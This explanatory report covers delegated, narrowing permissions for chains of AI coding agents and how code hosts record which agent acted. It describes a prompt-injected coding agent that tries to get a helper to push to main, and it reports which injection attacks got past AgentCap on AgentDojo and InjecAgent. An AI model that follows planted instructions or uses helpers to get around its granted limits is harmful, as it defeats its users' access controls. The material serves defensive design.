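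Few web services adopted such certificates. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) attributes this to some mix of slow cryptography, complicated software and the coordination that certificates required. It proposes a token, called a macaroon, whose permissions the holder can narrow using only keyed hashes, which are much faster to compute than signatures. The hosting company Fly.io chose this design for its tokens, though its post *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* calls macaroons "more talked about than implemented".

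### Macaroons

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of limits called caveats, and one keyed hash (HMAC), which nobody can compute without a secret key. Suppose the host makes a macaroon for the planning agent. It chooses a secret root key, which it never shares, and computes two hashes:

```
h0 = HMAC(root key, "token 7f3a")
h1 = HMAC(h0, "branch starts with fix-")
```

The planning agent receives the identifier, the caveat and `h1`. To make a narrower token for the coding agent, it adds a caveat and uses `h1` as the key for the next hash. The coding agent can then do the same for the testing agent:

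```
h2 = HMAC(h1, "branch = fix-418")
h3 = HMAC(h2, "action = read")
```

Each agent passes on all the caveats so far but only the newest hash, and neither agent has to contact the host. A real token would also have a caveat with an expiry time.

When the testing agent uses its token, it sends the identifier, the three caveats and `h3`. The host looks up the root key, recomputes the hashes in order and compares the last one with `h3`. It then checks the request against every caveat. To remove "action = read", the testing agent would have to supply `h2`, which it can't work out from `h3`. Adding a caveat can't widen a macaroon's permissions, because the older caveats still apply. If the agent added "branch = main", no branch would satisfy all the caveats, so the host would reject every request.

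A caveat can also require evidence from another service. Suppose acme wants the coding agent's token to work only while Ana is logged in to the company's sign-in service. The planning agent adds a caveat containing two encrypted copies of a fresh key, one for the sign-in service and one for the code host. The sign-in service checks that Ana is logged in, then uses the key to make a second macaroon confirming this, which may be valid for only a minute. The coding agent sends both macaroons, and the host checks the second with its copy of the key. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party caveats their main innovation, because the host needs no connection to the other service.

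Only a server that has the root key can verify a macaroon, and that server could also make a new one without any caveats. This hardly matters if the code host is the only server checking tokens. But if acme wanted its own test server to check them, the host would have to share the root key with that server, which could then forge tokens.

A macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who finds the coding agent's macaroon in a log can use it to push to `fix-418` until the macaroon expires. A caveat can limit the token to one network address or, better, require proof that the sender holds the coding agent's private key.

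### UCAN

UCAN, the User-Controlled Authorization Network, is an open specification that returns to public-key signatures. An earlier version by Zelenka, Holmgren and colleagues gives the aim as "sharing authority without sharing keys". Each holder signs a grant to the next holder's public key. In simplified form, the planning agent's grant to the coding agent might look like this:

```
iss (from):     planning agent's public key
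aud (to):       coding agent's public key
sub (owner):    Ana's public key
cmd (command):  /repo/push
pol (policy):   repo == "acme/shop" and branch == "fix-418"
exp (expires):  10:40
```

Commands form a hierarchy, so a grant for `/repo` would cover both `/repo/read` and `/repo/push`. Each grant has only one command, so to let the coding agent read and push but not delete, the planning agent needs either two grants or one grant for a broad command with a policy that excludes deletion.

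To use the permission, the coding agent signs a request and supplies the chain of grants. The host checks each signature and confirms that the receiver of each grant is the sender of the next. The first grant must come from the owner, Ana. Every grant must be valid at that moment, and the request must satisfy every policy in the chain, so the limits accumulate as they do in a macaroon.

Anyone who has the grants can check the signatures with only public keys. Acme's test server could therefore verify a UCAN chain without gaining the power to forge one. It would still need a trustworthy record that Ana controls acme/shop, since the signatures can't show that.

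A stolen grant is useless without the receiver's private key. A thief who has both can do whatever the grant allows and also sign further grants to their own keys.

Prakash (2026) criticises UCAN in *AIP*, a proposal for an agent identity protocol, because UCAN's nested tokens grow quadratically with the number of hops. This applies to versions that embed a full copy of each earlier token in the next, but the current version can refer to earlier grants by their hashes. Size needn't be a problem for signed chains in general either, since Prakash's own tokens grow by only 340–380 bytes per hop.

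### When one grant is narrower than another

AgentCap, the authorization system in *AGENTCAP*, defines attenuation with five conditions. A token allows action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e* and a remaining delegation depth *d*. A token derived from it, with values marked by a dash, must satisfy:

```
a′ = a    r′ = r    b′ ≤ b    e′ ≤ e    d′ < d
```

The new token keeps the same action and resource as the original. Its budget can't be larger, and it can't expire later than the original. The depth must fall with each delegation, so every chain of delegations eventually ends.

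These conditions are easy to check but rather rigid. A planning agent that may push to every branch starting with `fix-` can't derive a token for `fix-418` alone, because that would change the resource. Ana would have to give the agent a separate token for each action on each branch.

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, a draft extension to OAuth, uses a looser rule that allows subsets. If *C* is the set of everything a token allows, the rule is:

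```
C(child) ⊆ C(parent)
```

Each element of *C* pairs a tool with the arguments an agent may give it. The pairing matters when a token allows different actions on different branches. Suppose the planning agent's token lets it push to `fix-418` and read `main`. If the host compared actions and branches separately, it would accept a grant to push to `main`, because the token mentions both pushing and `main`. A host that compares pairs rejects the grant, because the token doesn't contain the pair "push to `main`".

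A program usually can't list every pair, so it needs rules for comparing limits. Under Niyikiza's rules, a single value may replace a list that contains it, and a smaller range may replace a larger one. The host has to reject any combination the rules don't cover. For example, it would reject an attempt to replace "`fix-418` or `fix-419`" with "any branch except `main`", since the new limit would allow many other branches.

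#### Whether to limit the depth

UCAN has no built-in depth limit. *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a comparison of delegation systems, calls a ban on further delegation an anti-pattern. An agent can always forward another agent's requests or share its key, so a ban only hides the delegation. Niyikiza keeps a limit because it bounds the length of a chain and the work of checking it, but warns that agents may reuse broad tokens instead of deriving narrow ones if the limit is too low.

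A depth limit helps against software that keeps creating helpers, but it won't stop an agent that is determined to share its access. Zelenka and colleagues point out that a UCAN holder can delegate further without the original grantor's knowledge. When Ana chooses the permissions for each grant, she should therefore assume that another agent may use them.

### The chain for issue 418

Ana has reserved branches starting with `fix-` for agents. At 10:00, she gives the planning agent a one-hour grant for these branches. The grants below follow the subset rule for actions and branches, and AgentCap's conditions for calls, expiry and depth.

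| | Ana to planning agent | Planning agent to coding agent | Coding agent to testing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read, push | Read, push | Read |
| Branches in acme/shop | All starting with `fix-` | `fix-418` | `fix-418` |
| Calls | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| Issued | 10:00 | 10:10 | 10:25 |
| Expires | 11:00 | 10:40 | 10:35 |
| Remaining depth | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The testing agent can only read here, so the coding agent has to commit the new test. The planning agent never needs to push, but it must have push access to pass that permission on to the coding agent. This extra access is a disadvantage because the planning agent reads issues written by outsiders. Ana could grant push access directly to the coding agent, but then she would have to write that grant herself.

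At 10:30, the testing agent asks to read a file on `fix-418`. It signs the request with its own key and attaches all three grants. The host makes these checks:

1. **Ana's grant.** The signature matches Ana's public key, and the host's records show that she may grant access to these branches.
2. **The planning agent's grant.** The signature matches the key that received Ana's grant. Both actions are on Ana's list, and `fix-418` starts with `fix-`. The numbers also pass: 80 is at most 200, 10:40 is before 11:00, and 1 is less than 2.
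3. **The coding agent's grant.** The signature matches the key that received the planning agent's grant. Reading is one of the two actions, and the branch is the same. Again the numbers pass: 20 is at most 80, 10:35 is before 10:40, and 0 is less than 1.
4. **The request.** The signature matches the testing agent's key. The grant covers reading `fix-418`, hasn't expired and has calls left.

The host allows the request. The cryptography takes very little time: AgentCap's median for a three-level chain was about 0.15 milliseconds.

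Each grant should also include a hash of the one before it. Suppose the planning agent has two similar grants from Ana, one for issue 418 and one for issue 419. Without the hash, the coding agent's grant could be attached to either. The log might then link its work to the wrong issue, and if Ana cancelled the grant for issue 418, the coding agent could attach its own grant to the one for issue 419 instead. Niyikiza requires the hash for this reason.

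The testing agent also holds copies of the earlier grants, including Ana's broad one. It can't use Ana's grant at the host, because the host would require a signature from the planning agent's key. But Neil (2026), replying to Niyikiza's draft on a mailing list, asks what would stop an agent from sending an earlier token back to another agent in the chain. Agents that accept grants from each other should therefore require the same proof of possession as the host. Macaroons avoid the problem because the receiver never gets the parent token's hash.

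#### A push to `main`

Next, the coding agent tries to push to `main`. The host refuses the push because the agent's grant only allows pushing to `fix-418`, even though its signature is valid.

A prompt-injected coding agent might try to get around its limits by signing a grant that lets the testing agent push to `main`, then having the testing agent make the request. The host would reject this grant at the third check, because `main` isn't among the coding agent's branches. Ana's own right to merge into `main` makes no difference, since she didn't pass it on.

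#### A child that outlives its parent

The testing agent's grant expires at 10:35, before the agent has finished. The coding agent signs a new 10-minute grant, which would expire at 10:45. This is much shorter than the coding agent's own 30-minute grant, but that one ends at 10:40. The host rejects the new grant because it would expire after its parent.

The host therefore has to compare expiry times, not durations. UCAN is more lenient here. It lets the grants in a chain have different validity periods but requires all of them to be valid at the time of use, so the testing agent could work only until 10:40.

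### Five helpers and one budget

Suppose the planning agent finds that the discount fault affects five parts of the shop. It creates five coding agents and gives each a grant of 80 calls. The host checks each grant separately against the planning agent's limit of 200 calls, so all five pass. Together they allow 400 calls, twice as many as Ana granted.

The attenuation rule compares one child with one parent, so it can't detect this. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain that narrowing works for permissions that agents can reuse but not for ones they use up. Two agents can both have permission to read a file, but only one can make the last remaining call. They note that each of Prakash's tokens limits its own spending but leaves the total to other software.

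The host can enforce the total with a shared counter. It counts each call against the grant the agent used and every grant above it. When the testing agent reads one file, its remaining calls fall from 20 to 19, the coding agent's from 80 to 79 and the planning agent's from 200 to 199. If any of the three had already reached zero, the host would refuse the request.

If five coding agents make 40 calls each, they use up the planning agent's balance of 200 calls. The host refuses the next call, even though each coding agent has 40 calls left on its own grant. If one coding agent gets stuck in a loop, it can use at most 80 calls, which leaves 120 for the others.

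*FactGate* (2026), a system that limits how much data agents can extract, charges all related grants to one root account, so creating more workers adds no capacity. Another approach is to divide the budget when the agent delegates. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, subtracts a helper's allowance from its parent's. The planning agent could give two coding agents 80 calls each and keep 40 for itself, or give all five 40 each. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol, reserves each helper's limit from its parent's remaining budget and also charges the parent for what the helper spends.

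Dividing the budget wastes calls if one helper finishes early and another runs short. It can also introduce arithmetic bugs. An early version of Concordat accepted negative allowances, so giving a helper −50 calls would have added 50 to the parent's budget.

A shared counter suits a code host better, because the host already sees every call. Signatures alone can't replace it, because the planning agent can sign five grants without telling anyone. The counter is harder to maintain across several data centres, because two that lose contact could each allow the last remaining call, and the agents would exceed the limit. Zhu and Wang prove that no design can keep a shared call available on both sides without this risk. To avoid it, the host must either divide the remaining calls between the centres in advance or refuse some requests until the connection returns.

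Refunds can also lead to overspending. Suppose Ana pays for two test runs and the planning agent gives one each to two coding agents. The second agent uses its run. The first starts one too, but the reply gets lost, so the planning agent assumes the run failed and gives the refund to the second agent. The second agent starts another run, and then the first agent's run finishes. Ana has now paid for three runs. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep an uncertain action charged until the service confirms what happened. In their tests with crashes, lost connections and repeated messages, spending stayed within the limit. Their guarantee depends on every paid action passing through a gateway that follows the rules.

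AgentCap might not catch the five helpers. Its gateway checks the remaining budget of the token it receives, and its chain check compares each child token with a snapshot of its parent's limits taken at delegation. *AGENTCAP* describes no counter shared between siblings, and all five grants of 80 calls are valid under its published rule.

### How AgentCap performed

AgentCap sits between an agent and its tools. The agent must state the purpose of each call, and software outside the model decides whether to issue a short-lived token. This software checks whether the policy permits that purpose, whether the agent has completed any required earlier step, and whether the new permission would form a forbidden combination with another. It also checks where important arguments came from. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the recipient can't come solely from text in an untrusted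 document.

The researchers tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions. They also tested it on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark with 1,054 attacks, to which they added 51 clean tasks. They wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and tasks and finalized them before the tests. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with and without AgentCap.

| | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with it | Tasks completed under attack without it | Tasks completed under attack with it |
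|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

When there were no attacks, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers ran each setting only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the drop in successful attacks is far too large to be explained that way.

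Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because they aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used tool-call arguments that the policy didn't protect, or passed through data that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The results therefore depend on how well people write the policy. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 74.9% of the attacked AgentDojo tasks and Progent completed 59.6%, but the comparison is complicated because a model, rather than researchers, wrote Progent's rules.

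These benchmarks mainly measure the checks on individual tool calls. The evidence on delegation comes from smaller, scripted tests, where AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated permissions or reuse them in an unrelated session. Another scripted test shows that a call budget and expiry time are not enough on their own. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, but a version with only those two limits let eight calls through before the budget ran out.

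AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each suspicious result. The agent loses write access after the second such result and all access after the third. A refused request counts as suspicious, so an honest coding agent whose permission list was too short could lose its access within three attempts. None of the 23 settings the researchers tried blocked the legitimate request, but each trial included only one such request, so this isn't much evidence about long tasks.

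### OAuth token exchange and transaction tokens

OAuth lets agents pass on access through token exchange. The planning agent sends its token to an authorization server and asks for a narrower one for the coding agent. The server applies its policy and issues a new token. When the coding agent needs a token for the testing agent, it has to contact the server too.

The token exchange standard lets the server list earlier agents in nested `act` fields, contrary to Prakash's objection that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. But Niyikiza points out that these fields are only informational and don't prove that each new token was narrower than the last. The host has to rely on the authorization server for that.

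When the coding agent's request reaches the code host, several internal services may have to handle it. If they all pass along the agent's access token, it may leak from any of their logs. To avoid this, the host can exchange the access token for a short-lived transaction token tied to that one request. According to Kasselman and colleagues, nobody can use the transaction token to start a different transaction or change the details of this one.

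*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds two fields, one for the agent that performs the action and one for the person or system that started it. For the testing agent's request, these fields could identify the testing agent and Ana. Unlike a chain of grants, they don't show how the permission passed through the planning and coding agents.

| | Who must be online for an agent to delegate | Hops the token records | Is narrowing guaranteed? |
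|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Only the agents | The limits added, but not who added them | Yes, by the chain of hashes |
| UCAN | Only the agents | Every hop | Yes, if the host checks the whole chain |
| Token exchange | The authorization server, at every hop | Earlier agents, if the server lists them | Only by the server's policy |
| Transaction token | The service that issues it | The acting agent and whoever started it | It covers one transaction, but has no rule for narrowing between services |

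### Extending OAuth or signing chains

The main argument for OAuth is that companies already run it, so administrators can keep their existing policies and tools. A central server can also log or refuse every delegation. OAuth can work between companies too. In the method that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, an agent exchanges its token for a signed statement, which it presents to the other company's server.

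A central server can also allow more than the attenuation rule does. AAuth, a separate draft by one of OAuth's authors, has a server check each agent's access against the overall task. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, AAuth deliberately doesn't require one agent's access to be a subset of the previous agent's. The planning agent could then bring in a coding agent that can push to `fix-418`, even if the planning agent can't. But Ana has to trust the server's decisions, because the tokens no longer prove that access only narrowed.

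Certificate chains make the most sense when agents create helpers quickly or work across several companies. An agent can delegate by signing a grant, even if every server is unreachable. The receiving service can check the grant without an account at the sender's company, and the signatures remain as evidence if somebody later disputes the server's log. UCAN also requires proof of possession, while the OAuth 2.1 draft only recommends it.

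Both methods still need a server for some tasks. Zagidulin and Caballero found that every system they examined needs a connection to detect cancelled permissions. Subramanian and Sengupta, who favour signed chains, think the delay of an online validity check is usually acceptable. A shared call budget also needs a common record.

For acme's three agents on one code host, working offline has little advantage because the host has to be online to serve the files anyway. Token exchange would work well if the authorization server refused every request for wider access and recorded each hop. Signed chains would be worth the extra software if acme worked with other companies' agents, or wanted evidence of each delegation that didn't depend on the server.

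A host may be able to combine the two approaches. The IETF draft and Niyikiza's both put signed chains into OAuth's existing token formats. An authorization server could issue Ana's first grant, the agents could sign the later ones, and the code host could check the chain and count the calls.

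## Recording which agent did what, and for whom

Before the testing agent read its file at 10:30, the host checked which key signed the request, which grants allowed it and who had issued the first grant. Unless the host records these details, nobody will be able to reconstruct them when the checkout page breaks again in March.

### What a useful record holds

Suppose the coding agent pushes its repair to `fix-418` at 10:24. A complete entry in the host's log would look like this:

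| | Entry for the push |
|---|---|
| Agent | Coding agent, key `acme-coding-3` |
| Sponsor | Ana |
| Task | Issue 418, received from the planning agent |
| Permission used | The planning agent's grant of 10:10, for pushing to `fix-418` |
| Action | Moved `fix-418` from one commit to another, with both IDs |
| Result | Accepted |
| Time | 10:24 |

The log should also record refused requests. The coding agent's attempt to push to `main` changed nothing, but it may be the first sign of a prompt injection.

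Today's logs record some of this information. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists four key fields: the action, a marker that the actor is an AI agent, the ID of the agent's session, and the person who started the session. The session can be used to find the task, but the list has no field for the permission the agent used.

On GitLab, an investigator has to combine several sources. If Ana wants to know whether an agent read acme/payments, the project's member list shows only that the agent's account had access. The session list shows that the agent ran, and for whom. A separate log records the agent's requests, but GitLab notes that it covers only the REST interface, not GraphQL or Git operations. An agent could copy the whole repository without appearing in that log, so Ana would also have to read the job logs, which show the commands the agent ran.

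### A name that anyone can type

A commit can name the agent that made it, but Git doesn't check that name. safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* describes how a developer showed in June 2025 that the name is easy to fake. The developer let Copilot's coding agent work on an issue, downloaded the result and found the agent's identity in the repository's history. They then made their own commit under that identity, and on GitHub it looked like Copilot's work.

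The fake had no green "Verified" badge. At the time, Copilot's real commits had none either, so the missing badge gave nothing away.

False credit can also arise without intent to deceive. Tools often name an agent in a trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-authored-by". In April 2026, Microsoft changed a default in its code editor, VS Code, to add Copilot as co-author of every commit that involved AI, even if only for an automatic completion. It's FOSS reports that the change came without a release note. According to heise online's *WTF*, some users deleted the line by hand and found it restored in the commit after publishing. A trailer may therefore mean that an agent wrote the whole change or that it only finished one line.

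### GitHub's session links and signed commits

When its own cloud agent makes a commit, GitHub names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Since March 2026, the commit message has also included an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer. This is a permanent link to the full session log, where a reviewer can see why Copilot made the change (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*).

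All of this was still text that anyone could copy. The signatures GitHub added in April 2026 changed that, because a commit's signature covers its message, including the names and the link. They also let the agent work in repositories that accept only signed commits. Before then, the developer behind the safnet experiment had to turn that rule off to use Copilot. GitHub had turned on signing for its other bots in 2019.

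#### Whose word the "Verified" mark rests on

GitHub signs Copilot's commits on the agent's behalf with its own key, according to Tenki, a company that sells services to developers. GitHub also runs the agent, checks the signatures and displays the "Verified" badge, so the badge on a Copilot commit is GitHub's own statement that its system made the commit and that nobody has altered it since.

That is good evidence that an outsider didn't just type Copilot's name. It would be weak evidence in a dispute with GitHub, or if someone had broken into the signing systems. If only acme held the coding agent's private key, the evidence would depend on how well acme guarded the key rather than on trusting GitHub.

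GitHub applies a stricter test to bots than to people. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a bot's commit gets the mark only if the request authenticates as that bot and contains no custom author or committer details. To protect her name, Ana can turn on "vigilant mode", which labels unsigned commits under her name "Unverified". Without vigilant mode, those commits carry no label, and few people notice that it is missing.

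The "Verified" mark also stays on a commit after somebody revokes the key that signed it, because GitHub stores the result of its first check and never repeats the check. The agent's old commits therefore keep their mark, but so does any commit that a thief signed with the agent's key before the revocation, which makes it look equally trustworthy.

Merging can remove a commit's signature. With GitHub's "rebase and merge" option, the host makes new copies of the commits on top of `main`. The original signatures aren't valid for these copies, and GitHub can't re-sign them without the committer's key. Squashing, which combines all of a pull request's commits into one, can also remove the agent's name. Teams can keep this evidence by choosing a merge method that preserves it or by storing the original commits elsewhere.

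### GitLab's names for one change

Git stores two names with each commit: the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who put it into the history. Usually they are the same person. GitLab uses the difference to record both the agent and the person who set it to work. If Ana starts the coding agent and it pushes its repair from the command line, the names are as follows:

| | Name recorded | Reason |
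|---|---|---|
| Merge request author | Ana | She can't approve her own merge request |
| Git committer | Ana | An optional rule keeps committers from approving |
| Git author | The agent's account | The agent wrote the change |
| Audit event | The agent's account, "on behalf of @ana" | The entry shows who acted and for whom |

A merge request is GitLab's equivalent of a pull request. GitLab treats prompting an AI system to write code the same as writing it, so Ana is the merge request's author even though the agent opened it.

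The audit rule applies from GitLab version 19.3. Previously, an event of this kind named only the person, as if that person had acted alone. GitLab's *Attribute audit events to service account with human author* explains that the event's author ID is now that of the agent's account, and separate fields hold the person's ID and name. GitLab also stores the display name used at the time, so renaming the account later does not change the name shown in the event, as it would have under the old method.

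The log lists whoever performed an action as its actor, even if the action involves an agent. If Ana assigns a reviewing agent to a merge request, the log lists Ana, not the agent.

GitLab lists a known fault in which the activity feed names the person rather than the agent when an agent updates a merge request. GitLab also signs the commits it creates itself with its own key, not the author's or committer's, so users can't verify those signatures by following the usual instructions for checking them on their own machines.

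### The self-approval loophole

It might seem more honest to name the agent as the merge request's author. GitLab once considered this for a feature that repairs security flaws, because some customers need to know whether a person or an AI wrote the code. For approvals, however, it would have opened a loophole:

1. Ana asks the coding agent to change the pricing function.
2. The agent opens a merge request, and GitLab records the agent as its author.
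3. The project requires one approval from somebody other than the author. Ana isn't the author, so her approval counts.
4. Ana merges the change.

The rule is meant to involve a second person, but only Ana was involved. She, or anyone who had stolen her account, could have ordered a back door and approved it. Security and accounting standards such as SOC 2 and SOX typically forbid one person both to write a change and to approve it for release. When Ana is the author, GitLab stops her at the third step.

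Recording the user as the committer can also prevent her from approving her agent's code in someone else's merge request. Suppose Ben opens a merge request and his colleague Ana has the coding agent add a commit to it. The author rule doesn't stop Ana from approving that code, because Ben is the merge request's author. If the project has turned on the rule against approval by committers, that rule stops her, because GitLab records her as the committer.

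GitHub provides the same protection by showing Copilot as the author and not counting the requester's approval toward the required number. This is easier to read, because the page shows who wrote the code. GitLab's method works with existing approval rules, but it makes the merge request look like Ana's own work.

Both methods are a burden for a maintainer who works alone. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let approvals from Copilot's code review count toward the required number. The setting is off by default, and a repository can restrict it to certain files. With it on, in a project that requires only one approval, Ana could write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without another person reading it. Some teams will accept that for documentation. For the pricing function, the rule should require approval from a person who didn't commission the work.

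### Runs that no person starts

If Ana schedules the testing agent to run every night, no person makes the request, so GitLab can't check a person's access alongside the agent's. The role of the agent's account is then the only limit on what the agent may do.

In GitLab's *Enable SAs to run system-triggered Duo flows without composite identity*, a system-triggered flow runs under a service account that must be active, belong to the project and have been created for that project or its group. The account's token lasts an hour and does not identify a user. The `trigger_source` field records whether a person, the system or a schedule started the run, and nobody can change it afterwards. GitLab's *Sessions* describes a label on comments and tasks that reads "triggered by a schedule" for a scheduled run and "on behalf of @ana" for a run started by a user named Ana.

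The agent's account is both author and committer of the commits from a scheduled run, so the committer rule can't keep Ana from approving them, even if she wrote the agent's instructions. An investigator can find her through a separate audit event that records who set up the schedule. It would be safer to copy the sponsor's name into every scheduled run and treat the sponsor as the requester when counting approvals.

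GitLab also plans to change the listed author of an agent's notes. Currently, the agent is listed as the author of its comments, and a line above them names the person. Once two new settings are on, GitLab will store the person who started the session as the author, including for the automatic notes that a session has started, finished or failed. A program that reads only the author field would then attribute the agent's comments to Ana, so it will need to read the session label too.

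### What the record is good for

In March, Ana can trace the line that broke the checkout page to the commit that last changed it and see that the coding agent wrote that commit. On GitHub, she can follow the link to the session and check whether the agent misread issue 418 or followed a planted instruction. On GitLab, the session may be gone, because GitLab deletes sessions 30 days after their last activity. GitHub's audit view for agents goes back 180 days, which covers a December commit in March but not in July. A team that expects to investigate old faults should export the task and its session log while they still exist.

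If Ana decides to disable the coding agent, the same record gives her a list of its other changes to review.

Attribution also lets a team build a track record for each agent. Until August 2026, GitHub's usage figures put all agent activity in "effectively a single bucket" (GitHub, *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity*, 2026). GitHub now gives each recognised outside agent an ID that stays the same when its display name changes. The figures count sessions and tasks started, so they don't measure the quality of an agent's work.

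A team could roughly measure the quality of an agent's work by counting how often people undo it. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared three coding agents with people in the same projects. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's. They reverted 1.38% of commits by OpenHands, an open-source agent, and 1.03% of those by people in the same projects. These figures can't be used to rank the tools, because people choose which jobs to give them, and OpenHands often works on new projects, where experiments are common. Ana would learn more by comparing her own coding agent's revert rate on the same kind of task before and after a change of model.

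### Agents that never declare themselves

None of this covers an agent that works under a person's name. Ana could ask a chatbot for a function, paste it into a file and commit it as her own, and the host would have no agent activity to record. Many agents' work also appears under a developer's name without any pasting. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), pull requests from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come from developers' own accounts, as do most of those from Cursor, another coding tool.

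Khosravani and Mockus tried to measure how much agent work goes unseen by searching more than 180 million public repositories for four kinds of trace and checking samples by hand.

| Trace | Share of checked matches that were correct |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | 90.5% |
| A tag in the author's name, such as "(aider)" | 86.8% |
| A configuration file, such as `CLAUDE.md` | 92.0% |

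The percentages come from their data up to April 2026. In the previous set, from October 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but searching for its account alone found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The rest named Claude Code in the commit message, so a host that recognised agents only by account would have missed nearly all of the commits.

Even combined, the four methods of detecting AI tool use give only a minimum count, because the researchers can't count work that left no trace. In data from December 2024, Cursor's configuration file appeared in 28,909 projects but its name appeared in no commits, although a configuration file doesn't prove that anyone used the tool.

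Counting pull requests gives a different picture from counting commits. AIDev, a separate collection, held 814,522 pull requests by Codex but only 5,137 by Claude Code. Khosravani and Mockus found 843 commits by Codex, and they attribute much of the difference to squashing, which removes Codex's name when its work reaches the main branch.

The "human" side of such collections is unreliable too. In *AgenTag* (2026), Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI authorship in at least 5% of AIDev's supposedly human pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) removed 1,044 pull requests from its human set after manual checks showed that agents had created some of them.

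#### Guessing from the code

An agent that doesn't name itself might still be identifiable by its style. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent or Human?* on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They took commits in which agents had declared themselves, removed the declarations, and trained classifiers to recognize such commits in repositories not used in training.

The best program that the researchers ran on the full test set ranked an agent's commit above a person's 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But agents made only 5.9% of the commits, or about 590 in every 10,000. At the threshold the researchers chose, the program would flag about 880 of those 10,000 commits, and only about 290 of the flagged commits would come from agents. About two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, and the program would miss about half of the agents' commits.

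Most of the signal came from the length of the commit message. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words and people's had 10, so a user could hide the agent by asking for shorter messages. When the researchers compared commits of similar size, the program's 86% for Claude Code fell to 60%. When they left Claude Code out of the training data, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. GPT-6 Sol, a recent language model, did about as well as the specialised programs on a smaller sample.

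The true error rate could differ, because some commits labelled human may have come from undeclared agents, and flagging those would have been correct. Horikawa and colleagues also point out that an agent whose signature they removed may behave differently from one whose user wanted to hide it.

A wrong guess about whether AI wrote a contribution has social consequences for the maintainer. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request that changed 95 files in an open-source media player. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The commits carried no agent signature, and nothing else in the repository could show whether AI had generated the code.

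The researchers recommend recording attribution when the agent makes the commit, in a form that survives merging, such as signed metadata. A project can also require a declaration and have its automated tests check for one, which catches people who forget but not those who lie. Agent keys don't solve this problem, because although a valid signature can prove that an agent took part, a missing one can't prove that a person worked alone.

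### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

A record can be trusted only as far as the people who can change it. The wfx-loot attacker deleted workflow runs and their logs using only a stolen token. An administrator with database access could rewrite an entry on a GitLab server that acme ran itself.

Sending a copy of the records elsewhere is the simplest protection. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes how a large company can send its agents' prompts, responses and tool calls to its own log store as they happen. GitHub trims records that exceed one megabyte, so the copy of a long session may be incomplete. The copy also needs to be secure, since prompts can contain private code and passwords.

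A tamper-evident log uses hashes to reveal changes. In its basic form, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

```
h1 = hash(entry 1)
h2 = hash(h1, entry 2)
h3 = hash(h2, entry 3)
```

If somebody edits entry 1, all three hashes change. An administrator could recompute them all, so somebody outside acme has to keep a copy of the latest hash. Anyone can then recompute the chain and compare the result with that copy.

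Recomputing everything is slow when the log has millions of entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, covers everything. With eight entries, it looks like this:

```
A = hash(entry 1, entry 2)    B = hash(entry 3, entry 4)
C = hash(entry 5, entry 6)    D = hash(entry 7, entry 8)
E = hash(A, B)                F = hash(C, D)
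root = hash(E, F)
```

Suppose entry 3 is the coding agent's push. To prove the push is in the log, the host gives Ana entry 4 and the hashes A and F. She computes B, then E, then the root, and compares it with the root the outsider kept. A real log hashes each entry first, so Ana would receive the hash of entry 4 instead of its contents.

Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof that an event is in it. *Right to History* (2026), which applies this method to AI agents' actions, cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes. A similar proof shows that yesterday's log is an unchanged part of today's. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that secure websites use, has long used both kinds of proof.

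The outside copy of the root could be with an auditor, another company or a public blockchain, as in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). Acme and the code host must not be able to change it, and everyone must check the log against the same root. Otherwise a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show each to a different person.

Hashes don't stop an operator from recording a false action in the first place or leaving out a real one. If every entry includes the agent's signed request, the operator can't invent an action without the agent's private key. Omissions are harder to detect, but the agent's signing program could keep the host's signed responses as receipts, and Ana could compare them with the log.

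### Who answers for a named agent

Even if a log accurately records which agent took each action, the agent is a program that nobody can dismiss, fine or sue. Each entry therefore also needs to name the agent's sponsor.

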